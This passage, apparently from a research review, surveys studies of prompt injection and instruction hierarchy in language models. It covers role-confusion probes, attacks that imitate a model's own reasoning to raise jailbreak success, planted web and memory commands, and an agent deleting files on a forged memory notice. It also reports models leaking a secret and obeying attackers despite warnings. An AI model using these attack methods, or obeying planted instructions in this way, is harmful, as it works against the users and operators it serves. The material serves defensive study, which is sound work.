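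The probes measure only a model's activations, so to connect these to behaviour, Ye and colleagues placed text that imitated a model's reasoning in user messages and web pages. A model is supposed to act on its own conclusions without examining them again, so if it mistakes an outsider's text for its own conclusions, it should comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

Imitated reasoning raised the average attack success rate on StrongREJECT to about 60 per cent across the six OpenAI models, none of which had exceeded 4 per cent before. The rate was above 80 per cent for both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17 to 52 per cent for the three GPT-5 models.

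In tests where agents summarised a web page, an ordinary planted command succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26 per cent. Adding imitated reasoning raised the rates to between 56 and 70 per cent.

The researchers ran two further tests to find out why the attack worked. In the first, they replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, and the success rate fell only from 63 to 60 per cent. Persuasion therefore seems an unlikely explanation, since a bad argument should persuade less than a good one. In the second, they used a language model to reword each imitation, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style of the target model's reasoning. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

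The probe scores for gpt-oss-20b changed in the same direction. The original imitations averaged 79 per cent for reasoning, higher than the 68 per cent for the model's genuine reasoning. The reworded versions scored 29 per cent for reasoning and 63 per cent for user, so the probe assigned most of them to their true source.

Ye and colleagues then pooled the original and reworded versions, 626 attempts in total, and sorted them by reasoning score. Attacks succeeded 9 per cent of the time in the lowest group and 90 per cent in the highest. Much of this rise could come from mixing two kinds of text, so it may be weaker evidence than it appears that greater confusion makes an attack more likely to work. The original imitations succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on this model and the reworded ones seldom did, so any measure that separated the two versions would produce a similar rise,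 even if it had nothing to do with message roles.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the malicious command the same. The researchers wrote 212 short frames for it, some stating that the text came from a user, some that it came from a tool, and some giving no source. They placed the framed command in Wikipedia articles, asked an agent to summarise the articles, and measured the user score of the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2 per cent in the group with the lowest user scores to 70 per cent in the group with the highest.

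The stated source had a large effect on the user score. Frames that named a user made up 24 per cent of the total but all of the top 5 per cent by user score. When Ye and colleagues compared frames that stated the same source, however, a user score ten points higher still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, so the score helps predict success even when the stated source is known.

All 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b, the only model that often obeyed planted commands in the earlier agent test. The others obeyed them so rarely that the same experiment might have produced almost no successes to explain.

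### Does role confusion cause the attacks to work?

Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card. He found effects in the same direction as the originals, but of different sizes. He then asked whether the probe measures what makes the attack succeed or only something that accompanies success. If it only measures something that accompanies success, changing that thing would not stop the attack.

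The rewording test cannot settle this, because rewording changes the style, the reasoning score and probably much else. Mogford therefore tried to change the reasoning score without changing the text, using steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to the model's activations as it runs. On 16 harmful requests, he raised the reworded imitations to a reasoning score of about 0.93. They succeeded 25 per cent of the time, while the original imitations at the same score succeeded 75 per cent.

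Mogford's method was too weak for this result to count against the theory, even though it at first seemed to show that the reasoning score made no difference. As a check, he also steered the model in a direction taken from the difference between successful and refused attacks. This should have changed the success rate if his method could change it at all, but the rate barely changed. It fell from 75 to 62 per cent (12 successes to 10) for the original imitations, and from 25 to 19 per cent for the reworded ones.

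Next, he replaced the activations for the original imitation with those for its reworded version. This cut the success rate from 75 to 25 per cent, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. So disrupting the activations may have been enough to stop the model complying, whether or not they concerned the message role.

Two of his other findings favour the view that the probe's score tracks compliance without causing it. About 95 per cent of the difference in activations between the original and reworded versions lay outside the directions that the probe uses. This is weak evidence, because rewording a passage changes many things that don't affect whether a model complies, and the remaining 5 per cent could still be the part that matters. A more serious problem for the theory is that the reasoning score no longer predicted success once he compared only texts in the same style.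 This would be expected if the rise from 9 to 90 per cent came mainly from mixing two kinds of text, although with 16 requests there was little variation to detect.

In a reply to Mogford, one of the paper's authors agreed that the probe's direction is a measurement and not the internal cause. The team's early steering experiments had looked promising but were not robust. The author said the paper's causal claim is instead that role confusion makes prompt injection succeed, however the model represents that confusion internally.

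The author's argument relies mainly on the 1,000 agent attempts. Researchers cannot set a model's confusion directly, but they can vary the frame around a fixed command and see whether the user score and the success rate change together. Compliance comes after the measurement, so it cannot have caused the score. A third factor could have caused both, but it would have to change with the real role tag, respond to a false statement about the source, and influence whether the model complies. The author thinks any realistic such factor would be the perceived role or a part of it.

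The argument is reasonable but leaves the third factor ambiguous. It could be how much a passage looks like an instruction to carry out. User tags would increase this, and so would a statement that a user wrote the text. A model could then treat the command as an instruction without mistaking who wrote it. The author might call this part of the perceived role, but the difference matters to developers. Clearer information about sources should help if the model has mistaken the source, but may not help much if it obeys anything that looks like an instruction. The author also accepted that the case is weaker for imitated reasoning, where the rewording changes many things at once.

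Yu and colleagues changed which tool a model chose by editing its activations, but the results gave the theory mixed support. They found the direction in the activations that best separated instructions from data, then swapped only the component along that direction between prompts asking for two different tools. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, this changed the choice of tool in 82 to 98 per cent of 100 pairs, while swapping everything except that component changed it in 4 to 7 per cent. Swapping the component in layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, although a probe could already identify the role by layer 16.

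However, both prompts in each pair were genuine requests and differed only in which tool they needed, so a direction that only distinguished instructions from data should have differed little between them. The direction probably also carries other information that affects the choice of tool, and Yu and colleagues say that the test does not isolate the role.

Their results with realistic attacks were less encouraging. On tasks involving the messaging tool Slack, planted instructions succeeded 34.6 per cent of the time. Editing the activations along the instruction-or-data direction left the rate almost unchanged. Editing along a direction based on the difference between successful and failed Slack attacks lowered it to 21.2 per cent, but such directions worked poorly on other sources of text. Information that a probe can read reliably may therefore be of little use for controlling what the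 model does.

People who built on Mogford's replication have since reported a steering method that does change how often a model complies with injections. If others reproduce this result, it would be the most direct evidence so far that internal role representations influence compliance.

### Role probes on newer models

Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work at the security company Operant AI, wanted to know which internal signals could detect prompt injection. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, they adapted role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They ran 2,000 attacks on each model and measured how well each signal separated the attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts.

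The theory predicts that successful attacks look more like privileged text than failed ones do, and they did on both models. The table shows AUROC values for the role probe and for Attention Tracker, a method that measures how far the model's attention moves from the user's task towards the untrusted text.

| Model | Role probe: successful attacks | Role probe: failed attacks | Attention Tracker: successful attacks | Attention Tracker: failed attacks |
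|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The result is not a strict replication, because Gupta and Tembey measured how much the planted text resembled system text, while Ye and colleagues had measured its resemblance to user text or reasoning. The choice of attacks may also have helped the role probe. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with versions that added a sentence presenting the planted instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. The added sentence might well make the text look more like a system message, yet the role probe's advantage on successful attacks was still small for Gemma.

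Attention Tracker separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better than the role probe on both models, so the role probe is not the best available predictor of which attacks succeed. A model has to use the planted text to obey it, so a measure of attention may be closer to the final decision. The result does not refute the theory, because confusion about the source could be one reason the model's attention moves.

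### Role perception and memorised attacks

How much the theory matters in practice depends on how models resist the attacks that fail. Ye and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, distinguish between telling sources apart, which they call role perception, and memorising attacks. Only role perception should protect a model against a command unlike any it has seen.

Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely on memorisation. Models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests still fail against people who keep revising their attacks, and the probes suggest that the models often misjudge the source of text. They think further training on attack patterns would have three drawbacks. Attackers could keep changing their wording until it no longer looked suspicious. The model would have to use some of its capacity to check text it should be able to trust, including its own reasoning. If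 it stopped acting consistently on that reasoning, people who read it would learn less about why the model acted as it did.

Suspicion can also interfere with ordinary work. A model that learns to distrust any request to upload a file will resist a web page's planted command to upload private data, but it may also resist a user who wants to upload a holiday photograph. A model with reliable role perception could obey the user and ignore the web page, even if both used the same words.

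Models can also confuse roles without an attacker. In their write-up, Ye and colleagues describe cases in which Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote something that sounded like a user's command and later treated it as a real instruction from the user. An agent that does this could authorize an action that a person was supposed to approve. A filter for known attacks would probably miss this, because there is no attack to detect.

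These are good reasons to want role perception, but the evidence that models rely on memorisation is less direct. A model could resist an attack without using either. For example, a model summarising reviews could ignore a command to upload a file because uploading is irrelevant to the summary, even if it didn't recognise the command as a known attack or correctly identify its source. Adaptive attacks could also succeed against a model with fairly good role perception if the attacker found wording that confused it. High success rates for determined attackers therefore show that the defences are brittle, but not what the models have learned.

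The attack results also come from only six models, all made by OpenAI. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning models at the time had an unusually distinctive style. The attack might work less well on models with a less recognisable reasoning style.

The write-up, last updated in June 2026, also says that leading closed models can now mostly resist the imitated reasoning. Ye and colleagues think these models have learned to reject text that does not sound like their own reasoning, which would still be a judgement based on style. They infer this from what the models write when they reject the attack. Role probes would test this better, but they require a model's activations, which outside researchers cannot access for closed models.

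## Whether models miss the conflict or notice it and still obey the wrong instruction

When the bookshop's assistant gives away an ending because a customer asked for a summary of every chapter, it may have missed the conflict with its system message, or noticed it and answered anyway.

A developer would respond differently in each case. If the model missed the conflict, clearer marking or a warning should help, as supporters of prompt structure expect. If it noticed the conflict and obeyed the customer anyway, pointing it out adds no information, and the developer needs a better-trained model or software that blocks the reply. Role probes by Ye and colleagues suggest a third case between these, where a model notices that two instructions clash but mistakes who wrote one of them.

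### Finding the step that fails

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the failure in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They divided the task into three steps: identifying the relevant instructions, working out which take priority, and writing a reply that follows that decision. They assigned each failed reply to the first step that went wrong.

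The test used conflicts between system and user messages from *IHEval*, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges inserted between the two messages. Three models each answered 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 safety conflicts at each of the three conversation lengths. A program checked the replies. A judge model, told which instruction should have taken priority, then read the reasoning behind each failure and identified the step where it went wrong.

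Failures generally became more common as conversations grew longer. On the simple rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when nothing separated them, but in longer conversations its reasoning increasingly left out something relevant. Gemma-4-31B-IT changed in the same way, though it failed much less often. On safety conflicts, Qwen still mostly ranked the instructions wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right decision and then didn't follow it. In one safety test, the system message contained a secret code, and the user asked for pseudocode describing that message. The model reasoned that its reply must not contain the secret code, but included it in the pseudocode.

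These results support the view that models miss the conflict in some failures and notice it but obey the wrong instruction in others. The share of each is less certain because the paper classifies missed conflicts inconsistently. Its definitions count them as ranking failures, but according to its appendix, the software assigned them to the identification step. Mistaking the source of an instruction also counts as a ranking failure, so that category combines role confusion with cases in which the model identified the source correctly but ignored its rank. A model may also notice a conflict without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh do not treat as a complete record.

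In a separate test, the researchers told Gemma to reply only in English and later asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. It kept to English 61.7 per cent of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Yet when they asked whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, Gemma answered almost perfectly at every length. The rule was therefore still available to Gemma, and it could find the conflict when the question told it to look for one, but it may not have noticed the conflict while writing in French.

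### General and specific warnings

If models miss conflicts, a warning that names the conflict should work better than a general one. Kariyappa and Suh tested both on Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Their general warning was a system message placed after the conflicting request. It told the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction if there was a conflict and still do the rest of the task. This warning sharply reduced failures on the simple rules, but it could make Claude Sonnet 4.6 do worse on safety conflicts.

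The specific warning came from an input monitor, a second run of the same model that only checks for conflicts. If it finds one, the software discards the reply in progress, adds a message about which kind of rule to follow and which kind of request to ignore, and starts again. This reduced failures on the simple rules more than the general warning did. An output monitor, in which the model reviews its draft and rewrites it if necessary, worked best, removing 81 to 99 per cent of the failures. It increased the median response time by 48 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the input monitor.

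The extra gain from naming the conflict suggests that models sometimes miss it. But the specific warning also stated which instruction took priority, and that could have produced the gain instead. With either monitor, the remaining failures more often had correct reasoning followed by a wrong reply.

The table shows how often the input monitor detected real conflicts and how often it gave a needless warning when the instructions were compatible.

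| Model | Simple rules: conflicts detected | Simple rules: needless warnings | Safety: conflicts detected | Safety: needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 99.6% | 0.2% | 96.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4% | 2.4% | 93.0% | 0.1% |

Gemma and GPT-5.3 clearly did not simply answer yes whenever asked about a conflict. Their ordinary failures on the simple rules are hard to attribute to failing to recognise a conflict.

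The researchers also let an attacking model revise its message up to eight times, on 160 tasks. The general warning helped Gemma, made almost no difference to GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable. The input monitor cut attack success by 56 per cent for Gemma, 45 per cent for GPT-5.3 and less for Claude. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor had detected the conflict and warned the model, which obeyed the attacker anyway. This is good evidence that noticing the conflict is not always enough, though some of the warnings may have been too vague, because the monitor had to leave out secrets and forbidden words and could only describe the rule in general terms.

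### What the activations predict

Probes can reveal information that a model does not write down. However, the two main studies of conflicts between system and user messages trained their probes to predict which instruction the model would follow, and a model could favour one instruction without detecting that it contradicts another.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conflicting instructions, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. Just before the reply began, a probe could predict with an AUROC above 0.89 whether the model would follow the first instruction, the second or neither. Most of this information was present by about the tenth layer.

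Zeng also measured how far each instruction pushed the model towards or away from the first token of its reply. In 25.61 per cent of the system-user prompts, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions, which the paper calls conflict detection. The system instruction prevailed in only 10.92 per cent of those cases. When the user message attributed one instruction to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority, opposition was rarer, at 16.42 per cent, but the majority's instruction prevailed in 71.74 per cent of the opposed cases. The paper's caption describes both winning rates as shares of all prompts, but the 71.74 per cent can't be, because only 16.42 per cent of those prompts showed any opposition. Opposite effects on one token are only loosely related to noticing a conflict, because an instruction can make a word more likely without the model registering that another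 instruction forbids it.

Zeng then tried to make Llama treat the system message more like the majority's opinion by shifting its activations in that direction. The test used one question, about the capital of China, with one message asking for fewer than five words and the other for more than thirty. Strong steering shortened the reply whichever message asked for fewer than five words. Zeng interprets this as better instruction following regardless of role, but the steering may just have made replies shorter. When the system message asked for more than thirty words, steering moved the model away from the instruction it should have followed. When the system message asked for fewer than five, a random shift of the same size also shortened the reply.

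A larger study, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), had more success with steering. It tested eight models on 41 pairs of opposing instructions, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. All eight followed the instructions at least 94 per cent of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, models followed the system message between 10 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) and 96 per cent of the time.

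A probe on Llama's activations predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97 per cent accuracy, averaged equally over the two outcomes. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which message held which instruction reached 80 per cent, so the activations added 17 points. Probes did almost as well on Qwen2.5-7B, which also tends to favour the user, and on gpt-oss-20b, for which the system role helps. A probe's success therefore does not show that the model has ranked its instructions correctly. As Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out, a model that sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere.

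The steering vector was the average of the directions found by four probes, each trained on a different conflict. Adding it to Llama's activations at layer 12 raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent. With the single direction that best separated the outcomes, the share reached only 15.6 per cent. In two of the eight arrangements, the share stayed at the bottom of the scale, and a few successes were spurious. One reply switched to the future tense and passed a test for the present tense because the checker mainly looked for past-tense verbs.

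This shows that changing Llama's activations can change which instruction it follows, without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. But Llama may not have noticed the conflict, since the added numbers could have just strengthened the system instruction.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) comes closer to separating detecting the conflict from deciding how to respond. It tested customer-service assistants with attacks and ordinary questions. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could tell in early layers whether a message contained an attack, but changing the activations before layer 19 had almost no effect on compliance. This would be expected if the model detected the attack first and decided how to respond later. But some of the attacks used stock phrases about ignoring earlier instructions, so the early probe might have detected the wording rather than the conflict.

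### Conflicts that models do not mention

Contradictions can also occur inside a single message. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with incompatible requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences that also had to contain at least ten. Neither requirement outranks the other, so the researchers consider it best for the model to point out the conflict and ask the user which to follow.

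When asked directly whether instructions conflicted, GPT-4o scored 84.9 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when asked to do a task containing one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5 per cent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned them in 45 per cent of its replies.

F1 makes weak models look better than they are on this test. About half the instructions contained a conflict, so a model that always answered yes would average an F1 of roughly 66 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in both steering studies, scored 65.9 per cent. Its activations may predict which instruction it will follow, but this test gives no reason to think it can recognise a contradiction when asked.

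He et al. also tried a prompt that told models to check for conflicts and ask for clarification. On tasks with one conflict, the share of GPT-4o's replies that ignored the conflict fell from 97 to 4 per cent. But on tasks with no conflict, the model asked for needless clarification 40 per cent of the time. Even with the prompt, GPT-4o could not reliably tell conflicting instructions from demanding but consistent ones, so its failure to mention conflicts without the prompt may partly reflect real uncertainty.

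Models rarely mention the conflict in other tests too. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports that models given opposing personas often recognised the conflict when asked but seldom raised it in their replies. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that at most 2.92 per cent of replies that chose a side flagged or hedged the conflict. For the instruction hierarchy, though, mentioning a conflict matters less than resolving it correctly. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, Gemma-3-27B commented on the conflict in 34.3 per cent of its replies, yet moving an instruction into the system message barely affected whether the model followed it. Gemma-3's chat template merges system text into the user's message, so the model could detect the conflict but had no tag showing which instruction ranked higher. The newer Gemma-4-31B commented in only 4.1 per cent of its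 replies, but moving an instruction into the system message increased compliance with it much more.

### A retracted finding about recognition

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested agents whose stored memory contained both an instruction to preserve files and a forged notice ordering their deletion. Its first version, titled *Recognition without Enforcement*, seemed to provide strong evidence that models recognise an attack and obey it anyway. In that version, a keyword search counted GPT-4.1-mini as detecting the forgery 98.7 per cent of the time, although the model deleted the files 99.3 per cent of the time.

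The October 2026 revision says nobody should cite the first version for its headline results. The keyword search had mostly matched negated phrases, and two judges who read the replies found at most one in 150 that called the notice fabricated. In a new run that asked agents to reflect before acting, the agents expressed doubt in only 25 of 509 deletions. All ten systems tested also carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. Many of the deletions may therefore have happened because the agents were ready to act on anything in memory and noticed no conflict.

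Leong's probes are no better as evidence for the recognition claim. They identified the source of a passage with at least 97.5 per cent accuracy, but they were already nearly perfect at the input layer and fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters, so they were probably detecting formatting. Steering based on the probes did not change the outcome of any of 1,895 trials.

An agent also cannot verify a memory's claim to authority from the text alone, so Leong tested a check outside the model. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 trials the agent deleted no files beyond those it had permission to delete. Such a check works whether the model missed the conflict or ignored it. It does not assess whether a permitted deletion is wise, and a component with valid permission still caused deletions in 31 of 42 trials.

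### How far the studies disagree

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they counted different things as noticing. A model can answer a direct question about a conflict, mention the conflict unprompted, or have activations that predict which instruction it will follow, and none of these guarantees the others. The studies also tested different models, and we can infer little about Llama-3.1-8B, which may struggle at every step, from evidence that Gemma-4-31B can detect conflicts.

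A model may also notice a conflict but not know which source to follow. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by adding a rule that an agent's skill documentation must take absolute precedence over its memory. GPT-OSS then followed the documentation in 97 to 100 per cent of runs for three kinds of conflict. On format conflicts, Llama-70B's rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 39 to 65 per cent. Even with the rule, however, Llama-3.1-8B followed the documentation in only 41 per cent of factual conflicts and 36 per cent of procedural ones. Stating the ranking therefore helps some models without retraining, but it isn't enough for others.

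The results suggest that capable models often overlook ordinary rules in long conversations, where reminders help a great deal. When a model has to keep a secret or faces a determined attacker, it more often identifies the conflict and still obeys the wrong instruction. Nobody has measured the two kinds of failure on the same prompts well enough to say which is more common overall.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

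A better experiment would start with prompts on which a model fails and add one of four messages, each of similar length and in the same place. In the bookshop example, the first would be an irrelevant reminder. The second would say that a summary of every chapter includes the ending, which another instruction forbids, without saying which instruction to follow. The third would say only that system messages take priority over customers' messages, and the fourth would combine the second and third.

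If the second message fixed most failures, the model had probably missed the conflict. If only the messages that gave the ranking worked, it had probably noticed the conflict but ranked the instructions wrongly. Failures that remained after the fourth message would need training or outside enforcement. *XYEval* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares a general warning about misleading suggestions with one that names the exact suggestion to ignore. Naming the suggestion reveals both the conflict and the right answer, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the model missed the conflict or ranked the instructions wrongly.

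The experiment would also need non-conflict controls, to show whether a model had become more cautious in general. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) used a similar control to study models that judge evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra had picked a side in 44 cases where it should have withheld a verdict. When asked, it classified the evidence as two-sided in 29 of them (66 per cent), but it did so in only 7.5 per cent of the cases where picking a side was correct. This rules out the possibility that the model called the evidence two-sided every time it was asked, although the study tested conflicting evidence rather than conflicting instructions.

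For open models, researchers could train a probe to detect the conflict. They could pair system messages asking for English or French with user messages asking for either language, which gives two conflicting pairs and two compatible ones. Each instruction would appear equally often in both groups, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a single instruction. If the probe detected the conflict just as reliably when the model went on to obey the user, the model had probably registered the conflict. Researchers could then suppress that signal on prompts the model normally handles correctly, to test whether the model needs it to follow the system message.

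## Which part of prompt structure decides the winner: position, role or label

When the bookshop assistant obeys a customer instead of its system message, a developer needs to know why. The system message normally comes before the customer's message, has system tags instead of user tags, and reads like a policy rather than a request. An ordinary test of the instruction hierarchy changes position, message role and wording together, so its compliance rate can't show which one decided the outcome. Laddha and colleagues built the WhoWins benchmark to vary them separately. They use "label" for words that name a source, such as a line introducing what follows as the operator's policy.

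### Social labels and the system role

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier suggested that labels matter more than message roles. It tested six models from 2024 on 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. Each task was combined with six pairs of contradictory constraints, including English or French, capitals or lower case, and at least ten sentences or fewer than five. One constraint went in the system message, and the other followed the task in the user message.

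Each pair of instructions appeared both ways round, which made 1,200 prompts. The swap matters because models have built-in biases. All six were biased towards lower case over capitals, so without the swap, a system message asking for lower case would often have appeared to win regardless of its authority.

The main measure is the share of all replies that satisfy only the system constraint, $R_1$. If $R_2$ is the share that satisfy only the user's constraint, the priority adherence ratio is

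$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

If 20 of 100 replies follow the system message, 60 follow the user and 20 satisfy neither, $R_1$ is 20 per cent, but the ratio is 25 per cent because it leaves out those last 20. The table gives $R_1$ for the conflicts and, for comparison, how often each model satisfied a single constraint when nothing opposed it.

| Model | One constraint alone | System against user | System constraint emphasised | Constraints numbered and ranked |
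|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

Putting a constraint in the system message did not make it win. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" helped every model, but only GPT-4o then followed the system message more than half the time. Numbering the constraints and stating in the user message which number should win helped much more. Stating the ranking without numbering the constraints had no effect on the two GPT-4o models, perhaps because it was hard to tell which constraints "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" referred to.

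A revised version, *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds a test of social labels on three of the models. Both constraints were in one user message and were attributed to a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. The table gives the priority adherence ratio, with the constraint from the system message or the more prestigious source as the one the model should follow.

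| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues tested social labels on three models, and only the majority label had a clear effect in the expected direction on all three. They conclude that social hierarchies influence models more than the system role does. Every social label scored higher than the system role, but the comparison favours the labels. Each source's constraint came first half the time in the label test, so a label with no effect would score about 50 per cent. Against that baseline, the chief executive label barely affected Qwen. Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the chief executive.

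The system constraint, by contrast, always came first, in a separate message from the task. A score of 14.4 per cent is far below 50, so something about that arrangement hurt the constraint, but the cause could have been its position rather than its role.

A label can also strengthen a real system message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that wording the system message as coming from an authority raised compliance with it by 27 points on gpt-oss-20b but hardly changed compliance on Llama-3.1-8B.

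### Five sources and one naming rule

WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five conflicting instructions. The tasks are to choose a tool, choose where to write a file, format some output, put three steps in order, or decide whether to carry out a restricted action. Laddha and colleagues kept the text of each instruction fixed and changed how it reached the model. They tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, running each Qwen model with reasoning off and on, for a total of 26 model settings. A program scored all 1,887,356 replies.

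One scenario asks for the data that a website's accounts page should return. Five sources each want the field names in a different style.

| Source | Where the instruction appears | Style requested | "Account holder" in that style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | System message | camelCase | accountHolder |
| Repository settings | The same system message | PascalCase | AccountHolder |
| User | User message | kebab-case | account-holder |
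| Tool result | Tool message | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_HOLDER |
| Saved note | User message, after the task | snake_case | account_holder |

Under the instruction hierarchy, Qwen3-8B should have used one of the two styles in the system message, but it used the tool's style. It had called the tool again before answering, and the benchmark returns the same instruction each time, so the tool's instruction was both the most recent text in the conversation and the only instruction to appear twice. This trial alone can't show whether the model followed that instruction because it came from the tool or because it came last.

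### Order inside and across messages

To test the effect of order alone, Laddha and colleagues used the user's line and the saved note, which both have user tags. They put the two lines either in separate messages or together in the message containing the task, and tried both orders. Among replies that followed one of the two lines, the first line won 72 to 95 per cent when both were in one message and 23 to 63 per cent when they were in separate messages.

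This happened in all 26 settings, although the size of the fall varied. On gpt-oss it was about 20 points, which left the two lines winning nearly equally often. On the Qwen models it was 23 to 61 points, often large enough that the later line usually won. Order also mattered inside the system message, where the second of the two lines won only 11 to 36 per cent of the time.

Putting the conflicting instructions in separate messages has an effect of its own, which complicates the main measure in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study. They compared conflicts between system and user messages with conflicts in which both instructions were in a single user message. Moving one instruction into the system message raised compliance with it by 45 points on Gemma-4-31B and 20 on gpt-oss-20b. It lowered compliance by 15 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 26 and 29 points on two Llama models, which the paper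 therefore calls "anti-hierarchy".

But moving an instruction into the system message also puts it in a separate message. In WhoWins, the first line dropped at least 20 points when it was put in a separate message with the same role. The falls on Llama and Qwen2.5 may therefore come from the message boundary, and the gains on the other models may understate how much the system role helps. WhoWins did not test the Llama or Gemma models, so this explanation is plausible but still needs to be checked.

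The position of the task matters too. Across messages, Qwen 3 followed the later instruction 17 to 29 points less often when both instructions came before the task than when the later one came after it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may look like a correction. For example, a developer might ask for a summary and then add "in English" to amend the request.

### The operator's line

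Another experiment always put the operator's line or the repository settings first, in the system message (the developer message on gpt-oss). A conflicting line from the user, a tool or a saved note came later. The system line won 6 to 17 per cent of decided replies on Qwen 3, 12 to 42 per cent on Qwen 3.5, 63 per cent on gpt-oss-20b and 76 per cent on gpt-oss-120b.

Position explains part of the difference between families. When the user, tool and note lines competed in both orders on Qwen 3, the early line won 11 to 31 per cent of the time. Being early could explain most of the system line's weakness there, although it did even worse than other early lines. On gpt-oss, an early line without the developer role won 42 to 49 per cent of the time, so the operator's line did considerably better than its position would predict. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages,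 and developer messages above user messages, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The families also differ in chat format and in the software that ran them.

To separate the effect of the role from that of the label, Laddha and colleagues sent the same labelled line either in the real system message or as ordinary text in a user message. They placed it before or after the opposing line and always put the task last. The table shows how often the model followed the operator's line.

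| Model | System role, first | Label only, first | System role, last | Label only, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 10% | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 22% | 27% | 64% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning on | 42% | 47% | – | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 68% | 88% | 54% |

Qwen 3.5's chat template rejects a system message that isn't first, so one cell is empty. On Qwen3-8B, the operator's line did better as labelled user text in either position. On gpt-oss-120b, the developer role helped in both positions, especially the last. Without that role, the labelled line was weaker in the last position than in the first, so a late position helped only in combination with the developer role.

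These averages combine task types that had different results. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's line sent first won less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled user text. This was true in all 26 settings, including those with gpt-oss, by 6 to 49 points. In formatting tasks, no setting showed a clear loss, and the developer role helped by 11 to 14 points on gpt-oss.

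An operator's line with the system role may lose because a short policy has less influence next to a list of tools, not because of the role itself. All three chat formats write the tool descriptions into the system or developer turn, so the line sits beside them, while the labelled version comes after them. Formatting tasks offer no tools for doing the task, which fits this explanation.

Tool descriptions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the developer role helped gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points on the tasks about ordering steps and refusing actions, which also offered tools. A simple test would be to add unused tools to the formatting tasks. If the operator's line then began to lose, the descriptions would be the likely cause.

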